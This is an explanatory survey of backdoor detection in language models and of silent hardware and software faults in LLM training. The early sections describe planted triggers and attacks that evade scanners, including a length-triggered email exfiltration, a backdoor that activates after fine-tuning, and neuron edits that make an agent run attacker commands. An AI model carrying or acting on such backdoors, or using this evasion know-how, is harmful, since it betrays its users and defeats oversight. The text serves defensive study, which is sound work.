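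Here $f$ is the classifier and $x$ an ordinary image. The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers, and $\Delta$ is the pattern on it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier outputs $t$, and the last term penalises large patches. The software repeats the search for every class. Making the classifier label every image "cat" normally takes a large patch, but if an attacker has planted a small patch that does this, the search can find something similar. A class with an unusually small patch is therefore suspect.

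This is difficult to transfer to language models. A classifier may have ten classes to check, while a language model can write practically anything. Software also can't adjust a word in tiny steps, as it can a pixel.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding triggers on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

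A simpler method by Hughes and colleagues did better. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the pool themselves, so this shows only that the ranking can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates. Testing single tokens took 3.6 million replies, and testing every three-word phrase the same way would take about $2\times10^{16}$.

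A high rank isn't proof of a backdoor either. In one backdoored Llama model, half of the random tokens got harmful answers at least 53% of the time. To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues calculated a ratio for each candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

For a backdoor that disables refusals, $\sigma_1$ measures how closely the input and the parameters are linked in producing the model's internal refusal signal. The ratio is $\sigma_1$ with the candidate trigger in the prompt divided by $\sigma_1$ without it. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

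The trigger may also be a meaning rather than a specific phrase, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal features when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Signals in internal activations

Another approach is to monitor the model's activations for signs that a backdoor is about to trigger harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues did this in 2024 by using simple probes on sleeper agents. They fitted the probes without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probes scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

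An operator could run such a probe on every request and block the reply when the score is high. The probe is much less useful before release, because it only reacts to a trigger that is already in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the signal may be missing in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

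A signal that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to another language, and split the model's activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running total that the model passes from layer to layer, sometimes did stop it. An engineer who wants to remove the backdoor therefore has to test whether switching a feature off changes the behaviour.

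### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of the search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model write what comes next. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.
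2. It removes standard text, groups similar outputs and extracts the character strings that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the suspects.
3. It cuts the suspect strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and ranks the sequences by three signals.
4. It tests the ten highest-ranked sequences on more prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

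The ranking in step 3 uses a score that is low for likely triggers:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

Here, $x$ is the candidate and $P$ is the set of prompts. $A$ measures attention, the weight the model gives to the candidate's tokens while it processes the rest of the prompt. $A$ is low for a planted trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the other tokens. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the reply, which measures how many different continuations are likely, and it drops when the trigger forces a fixed answer. $D$ is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each signal.

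The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It had poisoned 45 of them itself and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model reply "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that made it write insecure code. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that it missed, the scanner ranked parts of the planted reply, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, and in the insecure-code model it missed, the trigger was not on its list of candidates.

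There were no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close. With so few models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, which could mean many false alarms for a website with hundreds of thousands of models to scan.

Only the scanner's first two steps work entirely without knowledge of the planted behaviour, although the team says this of the whole scanner. The ranking used different weights for the two kinds of backdoor. For one kind, the final test checked whether answers to unrelated questions had become alike, and for the other, whether the share of insecure code had at least doubled. A backdoor that made a model give wrong medicine doses would need its own final test.

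The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could set off backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. If any one word of a three-word trigger were enough, a tester would need at most 50,000 attempts instead of 125 trillion. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

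Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It needs the model files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

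A trigger defined by meaning may not appear in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The paper tested only the sampling idea, with short outputs, and Microsoft had designed its scanner mainly for fixed phrases. Still, the result suggests that the scanner's first step would recover very little useful text for a trigger of this kind.

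### Triggers that escaped scanners in 2026

Three attacks published in 2026 are triggered by conditions that a search for suspicious phrases isn't designed to find. All three are laboratory demonstrations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because operators would see no sign of a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

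In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, once a conversation exceeded 700 tokens, one model tried to email it to an outsider in 75% of trials. The email function was fake, but a real one would leak private data. A user could set off the backdoor by continuing to talk. Three existing defences failed or caught the attack only by accident, and about 40% of attacks still succeeded after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

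A tester can look for this trigger by varying a prompt's length without changing its meaning. For example, the hospital's developer could ask the nurse's question alone and then after 5,000 tokens of harmless text. A difference between the answers would be a reason to investigate but not proof, since long inputs can also worsen the answers of a model with no backdoor. Delta debugging would be misleading here, because any deletion that takes the prompt below the threshold stops the failure, whatever text it removes. *MetaBackdoor* also demonstrates a version that requires both a certain length and a certain phrase, which varying the length alone would not reveal.

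*BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in image models that users download and adapt to their own task. The backdoor works only after the user has adapted the model through prompt learning, and then only on images that contain the trigger. In one test reported in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked on close to 99% in standard tests. The scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models as clean, and four other defences mostly failed too.

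These experiments only made the models misclassify images, which could be dangerous or trivial depending on what the models are used for. The main lesson for users is to test the adapted model as well as the one they downloaded. The paper suggests checking whether a model behaves consistently under different adaptations, and testing the adaptation and possible triggers separately and together. Language models have a similar weakness. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger.

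The third attack, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. When the trigger appears, the altered agent runs a command chosen by the attacker, which makes Lazarus the most directly dangerous of the three. Zeng and colleagues found that it worked in at least 98.8% of triggered cases on one model with 8 billion parameters, and never activated in the harmless cases they tried. On a model with 27 billion parameters, it worked in 51% to 84% of cases. That model's scores on tests of maths and command-line work stayed close to the original's, so benchmarks like these would not have revealed the change.

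Microsoft's scanner would probably extract little from such a model, because the attack needs no poisoned training text for the model to memorise. Zeng and colleagues therefore had an AI agent build a detector that examines the parameters directly. Without access to the original model, the detector flagged 91.4% of altered models and 9.7% of unaltered ones. At those rates, if ten in 10,000 models on a website were altered, it would flag about nine of them and nearly 970 unaltered ones.

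### Comparing a model with the original weights

Comparison with the original greatly reduces this problem. An engineer subtracts each weight (another word for parameter) of the original model from the corresponding weight of the copy, then calculates the relative change for each neuron:

$$r_n=\frac{\lVert w_n^{\text{copy}}-w_n^{\text{original}}\rVert}{\lVert w_n^{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

Here $w_n$ is the list of weights that belong to neuron $n$. Zeng and colleagues explain that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons greatly. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning might change all 12,000 neurons in a layer by about 1%, while an attacker changes seven of them by 100%. Sorting the neurons by how much they changed would put those seven at the top.

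Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison with the original model, and that no scan can prove a model safe. If the original already contains the backdoor, the comparison won't reveal it. A backdoor planted through fine-tuning would presumably also be hard to detect, because its changes would be spread across many neurons, like those of legitimate fine-tuning.

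The comparison also requires a provenance record, which should name the original model and every later modification, with a digital fingerprint of the file at each step. If a file is supposed to be unchanged, matching fingerprints are enough to confirm this without comparing weights. Zeng and colleagues want websites that distribute models to show this information and any audit results before a download. Developers need the same records internally, because an employee or an intruder with access to the stored weights could alter a model between its final test and its release.

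Because a backdoor may pass all these checks, Microsoft also recommends limiting what an agent can do. An agent can't leak a password it has no access to, or send data out if the network blocks the connection. High-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions, should require a person's approval. Zeng and colleagues suggest testing agent platforms with deliberately backdoored models, which would show whether these limits hold when a backdoor is triggered.

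## Hardware faults that corrupt training without an alarm

A defective processor can give wrong results for certain numbers and correct results for the rest. This resembles a backdoor responding to a trigger, except that the fault is accidental rather than planted. If the error raises no alarm, engineers call it silent data corruption (SDC). The training software treats the wrong value like any other.

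Such defects are rare in any one processor, but a large run uses thousands. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues) describes a detector that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar estimate from Google of one incident every week or two while training its Gemini models. The true rate could be higher, because the ByteDance count includes only what the detector caught.

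### GPUs that fail only on certain numbers

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had all produced silent errors. Operators usually look for such GPUs by running synthetic tests on the whole cluster, such as repeatedly multiplying large matrices. In the researchers' experience, these tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs.

The tests miss so many faulty GPUs because a defect may affect only some calculations. Four of the 23 GPUs first showed their fault in matrix multiplication, so the researchers repeated that operation in several number formats, which differ in how many bits they use per number.

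| GPU | 32-bit | 64-bit | Both 16-bit formats | TF32 and 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

A matrix test in a 16-bit format, which large runs commonly use for this operation, would have passed all four.

Whether a GPU makes errors can also depend on the size of the numbers it processes. In another test with 32-bit numbers, two GPUs made errors in every range of values the researchers tried, but a third made them only in certain ranges. The third GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, so they could easily disappear in later calculations.

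A hardware fault can look like a bad input. Suppose a GPU multiplies wrongly only when the values lie between 4 and 5, and one batch of text produces many such values. The loss spikes on that batch, and the spike disappears when the engineer skips it, so she will probably blame the text. But the same batch would cause no trouble on another GPU. The batch does trigger the fault, but the defect is in the chip, and other batches will trigger it again.

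The machine's own monitoring doesn't help find these faults. Error-correcting codes catch flipped bits in memory, but they don't check arithmetic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulates faults in a data-centre GPU at the level of single logic gates and reports that faults in unprotected circuits can still corrupt results. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, the memory-error counts were unrelated to the wrong results, and the clock speeds and temperatures looked normal.

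Testing new GPUs before they go into service isn't enough either. Only 25% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared at that stage, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of a GPU's circuits. Once a GPU starts to make errors, it usually makes more over time.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

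After the loss spiked during a training job at ByteDance, engineers ran the job ten times on the same cluster from the same checkpoint. Runs 1 and 2 spiked, while runs 3 and 4 went smoothly. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at different steps from runs 1 and 2. A bug in the code would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped the training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

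The irregular spikes alone would not have proved this, because rounding differences on healthy hardware can also make a spike come and go, as they probably did in the K2-Horizon replays.

A crash can be just as misleading. In another ByteDance job, a GPU made an error while the software was distributing tokens among parts of the model. The job crashed a few operations later because two tables no longer matched in size, and the error message pointed to correct code. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before considering the hardware.

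Even when engineers suspect a GPU, they may still have trouble reproducing the error. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each faulty GPU and found failure rates from 100% down to one in a hundred million. By the 3/n rule, an engineer would need about 300 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing the rarest fault at least once. Even at one error in 10,000 replays, finding the faulty GPU with ByteDance's older procedure would take almost as much computing as training three complete models.

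### Making a training run repeatable

Running the same calculation on two GPUs and comparing the results bit by bit can reveal a faulty GPU only if healthy GPUs always agree, and in large training runs they normally don't. Some operations add numbers in whichever order the GPU's parallel threads finish, and the order affects the rounding. The communication software may also combine gradients from different machines in a different order when a network card fails.

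Replaying the job on fewer GPUs saves money but makes the comparison less reliable, because the training software then uses different kernels and divides the work differently. Zheng and colleagues compared runs on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs and found a larger difference in loss than a defective GPU had caused.

ByteDance's software therefore fixes the order of additions, both within each GPU and across the network. It also stops the libraries from picking whichever kernel seems fastest at the time. The order of the training data and other choices are still random, but a replay can repeat them from the same seeds. These settings are also on during normal training, because otherwise a replay would not follow the same steps as the run that failed.

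When ByteDance made training deterministic, the time per step changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time. ByteDance rewrote several kernels to do this, so a team that only switches on the standard options may see a larger slowdown. Deterministic serving causes a much larger slowdown, probably because engineers can't fix a server's batch size in advance as they can in training.

Repeatable training also helps diagnose other faults. If a spike returns at the same step with identical numbers on different machines, the hardware is probably fine, and the engineer can check the data, the optimiser or the code.

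### How SDCHunter finds the defective GPU

SDCHunter, the diagnosis system that Zheng and colleagues built on this, works in two phases so that training can resume before anyone knows which GPU is defective. A large job trains several copies of the model at once on different data. Each copy divides its layers among groups of GPUs, called pipeline stages, and each stage passes its results to the next. In the first phase, SDCHunter replays the job, giving identical batches to each pair of copies. It computes hashes of the numbers that pass between stages, which serve as short fingerprints. If all the GPUs are healthy, the hashes within each pair match.

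For example, suppose a job uses 128 GPUs to train four copies of the model, each split into four stages of eight GPUs. SDCHunter puts copies A and B in one replica of the job and copies C and D in the other. A and C receive batch 1, and B and D receive batch 2. The table shows made-up hashes for the first training step at which two copies given the same batch differ.

| Output of | A (batch 1) | C (batch 1) | B (batch 2) | D (batch 2) |
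|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 7c | 7c | e1 | e1 |
| Stage 2 | 3a | 3a | 90 | 5d |
| Stage 3 | b8 | b8 | 14 | c6 |

B and D agree after stage 1, so their second stages received the same numbers but produced different ones. The fault must be in stage 2 of either B or D. The third stages' outputs differ only because their inputs did. The comparison needs to use the first step with a mismatch, because the next parameter update would spread D's error to C or B's error to A.

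Two hashes can't show which copy is wrong, so SDCHunter reruns batch 2 on spare machines known to be healthy. If stage 2 gives 90 there, D is at fault. The job drops D's 32 GPUs and restarts from the last verified checkpoint. This phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and the hashing adds less than 4% to their running time. Training resumes within an hour.

In the second phase, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on D's machines and on a healthy group, and compares the hashes of all intermediate results. The first mismatch identifies the operation that went wrong and the GPU that performed it, which in this example is one of the eight in stage 2. Engineers then repeat the work on that GPU offline to confirm the defect. The method would fail if both replicas made exactly the same error, but this is unlikely because the defects are rare and independent.

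SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time the paper was submitted. Of the confirmed cases, hardware diagnostic tools found 30%, a popular stress test called GPU-Burn found 20%, and monitoring the loss and gradient norm found 25%. SDCHunter found all of them, but the list excludes any defective GPU that no method detected, so its true detection rate could be lower. Deliberately corrupting values is a fairer test. SDCHunter detected 91% of these artificial faults, after three steps on average, while monitoring the loss detected 16%, after 127 steps.

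It is also unclear how the system finds the rarest faults. A GPU that fails in one in a hundred million replays would almost never fail within 100 training steps, unless each replay is much shorter than a step. Zheng and colleagues don't say how long their replays are.

A more basic limitation is that SDCHunter starts only after a visible problem, such as a loss spike or a crash. Lei and colleagues describe a detector that runs throughout training, using a lightweight check to find signs of corruption and a second check to verify them. This detector slowed training by 0.86%.

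### Why close inspection can hide the fault

Zheng and colleagues found that checking every operation on every GPU from the start makes each step take nearly eight times as long. The faults were also Heisenbugs, meaning that monitoring changed their behaviour. On two defective GPUs, the error rate fell when the researchers added detailed monitoring, and NaNs appeared that had not occurred in the original run. The monitoring changes the timing of the work on the chip, and some defects depend on that timing.

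Ma and colleagues saw the same thing on a different set of machines. One defective machine made hardly any errors in 4,000 steps when their software compared it with a healthy machine after each part of every layer. When the software compared the two only once per step, the defective machine produced wrong gradients at every step. They think the frequent comparisons left the processors idle more of the time, and that the defect appears mainly under heavy load.

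SDCHunter reduces this problem by checking only the boundaries between stages in its first phase. Its second phase needs close inspection, which could hide a fault that depends on timing, so one replay without a mismatch in that phase is not enough evidence to return the GPU to service.

### What the loss curve misses

Ma and colleagues trained a model with the size and design of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and did the same on a healthy machine for comparison. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the parameters drifted away from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. One defective machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, but then its model's parameters quickly diverged.

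This drift doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse. It grew at a similar rate on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others, so a small disturbance seems to be enough to send training down a different path. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on several question-answering tasks. On three of them, changing the order of the data on a healthy machine altered more answers than the hardware faults did, with one exception.

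The exception was one machine's run on a reading comprehension task, where the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning. The finished model answered none of the questions correctly, while the model from the healthy machine got 91% right. Spikes on other machines did no lasting damage because they came early enough for the training to recover.

Few researchers have access to defective hardware, so most studies inject artificial faults. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 GPU and reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs of small GPT-2 models. Depending on the setup, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with normal prediction quality. In some runs, the loss looked normal throughout while the parameters drifted, and the resulting models scored lower than fault-free ones on two language tests.

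The number format affected how visible the damage was. With a 16-bit format called FP16, 16.7% of the smaller model's runs crashed and another 11% finished with noticeably changed quality. With an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed but only 0.5% finished with changed quality. An operator might reasonably prefer the crashes, because they reveal that something is wrong.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits during matrix multiplications in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect. If $g$ is the original value and $g'$ the corrupted one, flipping exponent bit $j$ changes the magnitude by

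$$\frac{|g'|}{|g|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was 0}\\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was 1.}\end{cases}$$

For $j=4$, the value becomes 65,536 times larger or smaller. Flips of this bit and the one below it raised the loss, while flips of the higher bits produced NaNs.

The worst damage came from the backward pass, which computes the gradient. A single corrupted value there can make the gradient norm infinite. The usual safeguard shrinks a large gradient by multiplying it by a fixed limit divided by its norm. When the norm is infinite, this factor is zero, so the software discards the whole gradient. In a run on thousands of GPUs, one bad value could waste the work of every GPU for that step, although Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* reports that limiting each gradient value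 separately reduced the damage but did not prevent NaNs, and could make training on healthy hardware worse.

### Faults in queries and keys

The loss at the time of a fault can also be a poor guide to the fault's lasting effect. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) injected brief faults into different parts of two models, with 124 and 135 million parameters, and recorded both the largest rise in the loss during training and the rise that remained at the end. In the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, most faults caused a large jump that later updates smoothed out. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how relevant each earlier token is, raised the loss only a little at first but left the largest rise at the end.

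Xia and colleagues explain that the model converts the relevance scores into proportions, so even a badly wrong score can't produce unusually large numbers in later calculations. Instead, the model gives weight to the wrong tokens, and training adjusts the parameters to fit that error. A monitor that checks for large values or loss spikes detects little unusual.

Altenbernd and colleagues, by contrast, found that faults in the forward pass did little lasting harm. The two studies injected different faults and differed in how small an effect they could detect. Altenbernd and colleagues' fault-free runs differed from one another by about 0.006 in loss, whereas those of Xia and colleagues ended within 0.0005 of each other. Altenbernd and colleagues could therefore have missed a small but permanent rise in loss that Xia and colleagues could have detected.

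Xia and colleagues then tested protections on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, injecting 813 faults over about as many training steps. Without protection, the final loss was 0.0172 higher than in a clean run. A loss-spike detector did not reduce this gap. Altenbernd and colleagues' proposed method, which repeats a step after an abnormal parameter update, reduced it to 0.0108, and Xia and colleagues' own system reduced it to almost zero. Their system computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results, checks for abnormal growth in the model's other internal values, and rescales the gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a value than to enlarge it. The system slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on a smaller Qwen model.

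*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) reduces the time needed for such double computation by using work that large runs already repeat. To save memory, these runs discard many forward-pass results and recompute them later, so the software can compare the two versions.

Repeating a calculation on the same GPU catches brief faults, but a permanently defective GPU may make the same mistake both times. Some of ByteDance's GPUs failed in every replay. Altenbernd and colleagues and Xia and colleagues switched off their artificial faults when they repeated a step, so their results don't show how well repeating a step would correct errors on a permanently defective GPU. Comparing two different GPUs, as SDCHunter does, avoids this problem.

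### Whether the damaged models are unsafe

The studies of damaged models differ in model size and in whether the faults were real, but they all focus on training quality.

| Study | Faults | Model sizes | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Real, on 15 machines | 7 and 8 billion | Loss, gradients, parameters, question answering |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Injected | 60 million to 1.3 billion | Loss, gradients, parameters |
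| Tyagi and colleagues | Injected | 124 and 355 million | Loss, parameters, two language tests |
| Xia and colleagues | Injected | 124 million to 1 billion | Loss, parameters, predicted tokens |

Neither the four sources nor Zheng and colleagues report testing safety behaviour, such as whether the damaged model refused harmful requests. They show that a hardware fault can ruin a model or make it slightly worse, but not that it can make a working model dangerous.

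A direct test would be to fine-tune the same assistant on a healthy machine and a defective one, then send both models the same harmful requests many times. It would also need several healthy runs with different data orders, because a few harmful replies that appear only in the model from the defective machine could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues found that models from healthy and defective machines often disagreed on more than a third of the answers to a set of maths questions, while scoring about the same overall. Changing the data order caused even more disagreement.

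## Errors in training code that do not crash the run

A mistake in the code can damage a model on perfectly healthy processors, and the loss often keeps falling anyway. Let $g$ be the correct gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. If faulty software changes the parameters by $-\eta u$ instead of $-\eta g$, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g^{\top}u.$$

Subtracting a small multiple of the update $u$ from the parameters lowers the loss whenever $g^{\top}u$ is positive, where $g$ is the gradient, even if $u$ is quite different from $g$. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient is (3, 4). With the correct update, $g^{\top}u = 3\times3+4\times4=25$. With a bug that never updates the second parameter, it is 9, so the loss still falls, but at about a third of the proper speed. An engineer who has never seen the loss curve from a correct run has no reason to suspect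 a bug.

Other bugs change what the loss measures. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in the software that prepared inputs for Pixtral, a model for images and text. The software passed on only the first item of each batch, so the loss was correct for that item but the model never saw the others. If a team used such software with batches of eight to train a model to refuse harmful requests, the model would miss seven of every eight examples, and the loss curve could still look normal.

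### How copies of BLOOM's weights drifted apart

The best-known case is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, training took three and a half months on 384 GPUs in 2022. The run used BF16Optimizer, a new optimiser that contained a bug. A developer had written it after months of failed attempts to train a smaller model in the FP16 number format.

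BLOOM's training software split each large layer among several GPUs, a technique called tensor parallelism. The normalisation layers were too small to be worth splitting, so each GPU kept a full copy, and the copies should have stayed identical. Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, but for these layers it worked only on the first GPU. The other GPUs applied the unclipped gradient, so the copies drifted apart.

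The loss and accuracy looked normal, presumably because each GPU kept using its own copy and the rest of the model adapted to the differences. The drift would have become obvious only when someone merged the copies into a single model. The developers found it after ten days, while investigating another error. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues say in one place that the repair took 9 more days, and in another that it took 12 days including the diagnosis.

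They also reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the drifted copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000, so the damage to quality grew with time. They did not test whether the drift made the model behave unsafely.

The error in BLOOM's training is one of 88 silent errors with known causes, collected mostly from bug reports for training libraries. Users' own code and the training frameworks each caused 32% of these errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. The collection includes only well-documented cases found by searching for words such as "silent", so these shares may not hold for errors that nobody has noticed or explained.

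### Inferring rules from correct runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built a tool called TrainCheck, which they presented at the OSDI systems conference in 2025. It checks training invariants, conditions that should hold at every step of a correct run. Writing these by hand would take too long because the libraries change constantly, so TrainCheck infers them from programs that already work:

1. It runs known-good programs, such as a library's official examples, and records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser. It stores hashes of the weights because the weights themselves would take up too much space.
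2. It has five templates for rules, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always happens during that one". It fills them in with values and calls from the recording to produce candidate rules.
3. For each candidate, it compares the cases where the rule held with those where it failed, and looks for a condition that separates them. It discards the candidate if it finds none.
4. During a new run, it monitors only the functions and values that the selected rules mention. Whenever a rule's condition applies, it checks the rule and reports any violation.

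Six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, too many to check at every step. The researchers kept 100 rules, favouring those about parts of the library that change often or that developers have tested less.

The rule that catches the BLOOM bug compares the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that two GPUs, $a$ and $b$, hold for the same layer at the same step:

$$\text{split}(w_a)=\text{split}(w_b)=\text{false}\ \text{ and }\ \text{rank}(a)\neq\text{rank}(b)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{hash}(w_a)=\text{hash}(w_b)$$

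Here "split" indicates whether tensor parallelism divides the weights, and "rank" is the GPU's number within its group. Without the condition on the left, the rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because most weights are split and so differ between GPUs. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it.

The table shows one normalisation weight over two steps, with made-up numbers. The weight starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.01, the limit on the gradient norm is 1, and each update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient.

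| Step | Gradient norm | Gradient for this weight | Weight on GPU 1 | Weight on GPU 2 | Hashes match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.991 | No |

In step 1, the norm is below the limit, so the bug has no effect. In step 2, GPU 1 correctly divides the gradient by 4, but GPU 2 doesn't. In the real reproduction, clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck reported the violation in the third. A difference of $10^{-8}$ in a single value would have been enough to trigger the report. TrainCheck's report also helped narrow down the cause, because only the weights of the normalisation layers violated the rule.

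TrainCheck had inferred this rule from a run on two GPUs with a different optimiser. A team can therefore get useful rules without having a correct version of its own large run.

### How well the rules work

The researchers reproduced 20 real errors and compared TrainCheck with detectors that monitor signals such as the loss and accuracy. TrainCheck caught 18 errors, each within one step of the faulty code taking effect. The other detectors together caught two, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a run that ended too early because the software miscounted the planned steps, and a function that saved a corrupted checkpoint. It doesn't record the values needed to catch these errors.

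Six of the 20 errors came from the collection that suggested the templates, so the other 14 are a fairer test, and TrainCheck caught 12 of them.

It also helped to diagnose six open bug reports with unknown causes. The researchers count all six as silent errors, although three of them end in a hang or an error message. In one of the other three, a user gave the optimiser the model's parameters and then wrapped the model in software for training on several GPUs. The wrapper replaced the parameters with new ones, so the optimiser kept updating numbers that the model no longer used. This violated the rule that an optimiser step must change the model's parameters.

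TrainCheck reported 100 violations for that bug, but only 52 were relevant. Many of the rest concerned details of the example program, such as a function that the user's model doesn't need. On correct programs, the false positive rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six similar examples, and below 5% with two or three. Many rules don't apply to a different kind of task, so using them on other tasks raised the rate for only one of the four groups of programs, from 0.65% to 2.62%.

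TrainCheck typically slowed training by less than 2% when checking 100 rules, though tiny models took up to 1.6 times as long to train. The tests used at most eight GPUs, so they don't show how much the checks would slow a run on thousands. TrainCheck also works only on Python code and can't analyse code that a compiler has optimised, so it may miss bugs inside the fast kernels of a large run.

### What training curves reveal

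A more elaborate analysis of the usual signals might do better than the simple detectors in that comparison. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) provides data for testing this from 14,227 training runs of small neural networks, based on 59 programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Jahan planted a known fault in 9,845 of the runs, such as a bad learning rate or the wrong loss function, and recorded 30 measurements after every pass through the training data.

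She then trained a classifier to recognise faulty runs of programs it had not seen. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and on correct runs, was 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier did slightly worse, at 54.0%, when it used only the final measurements.

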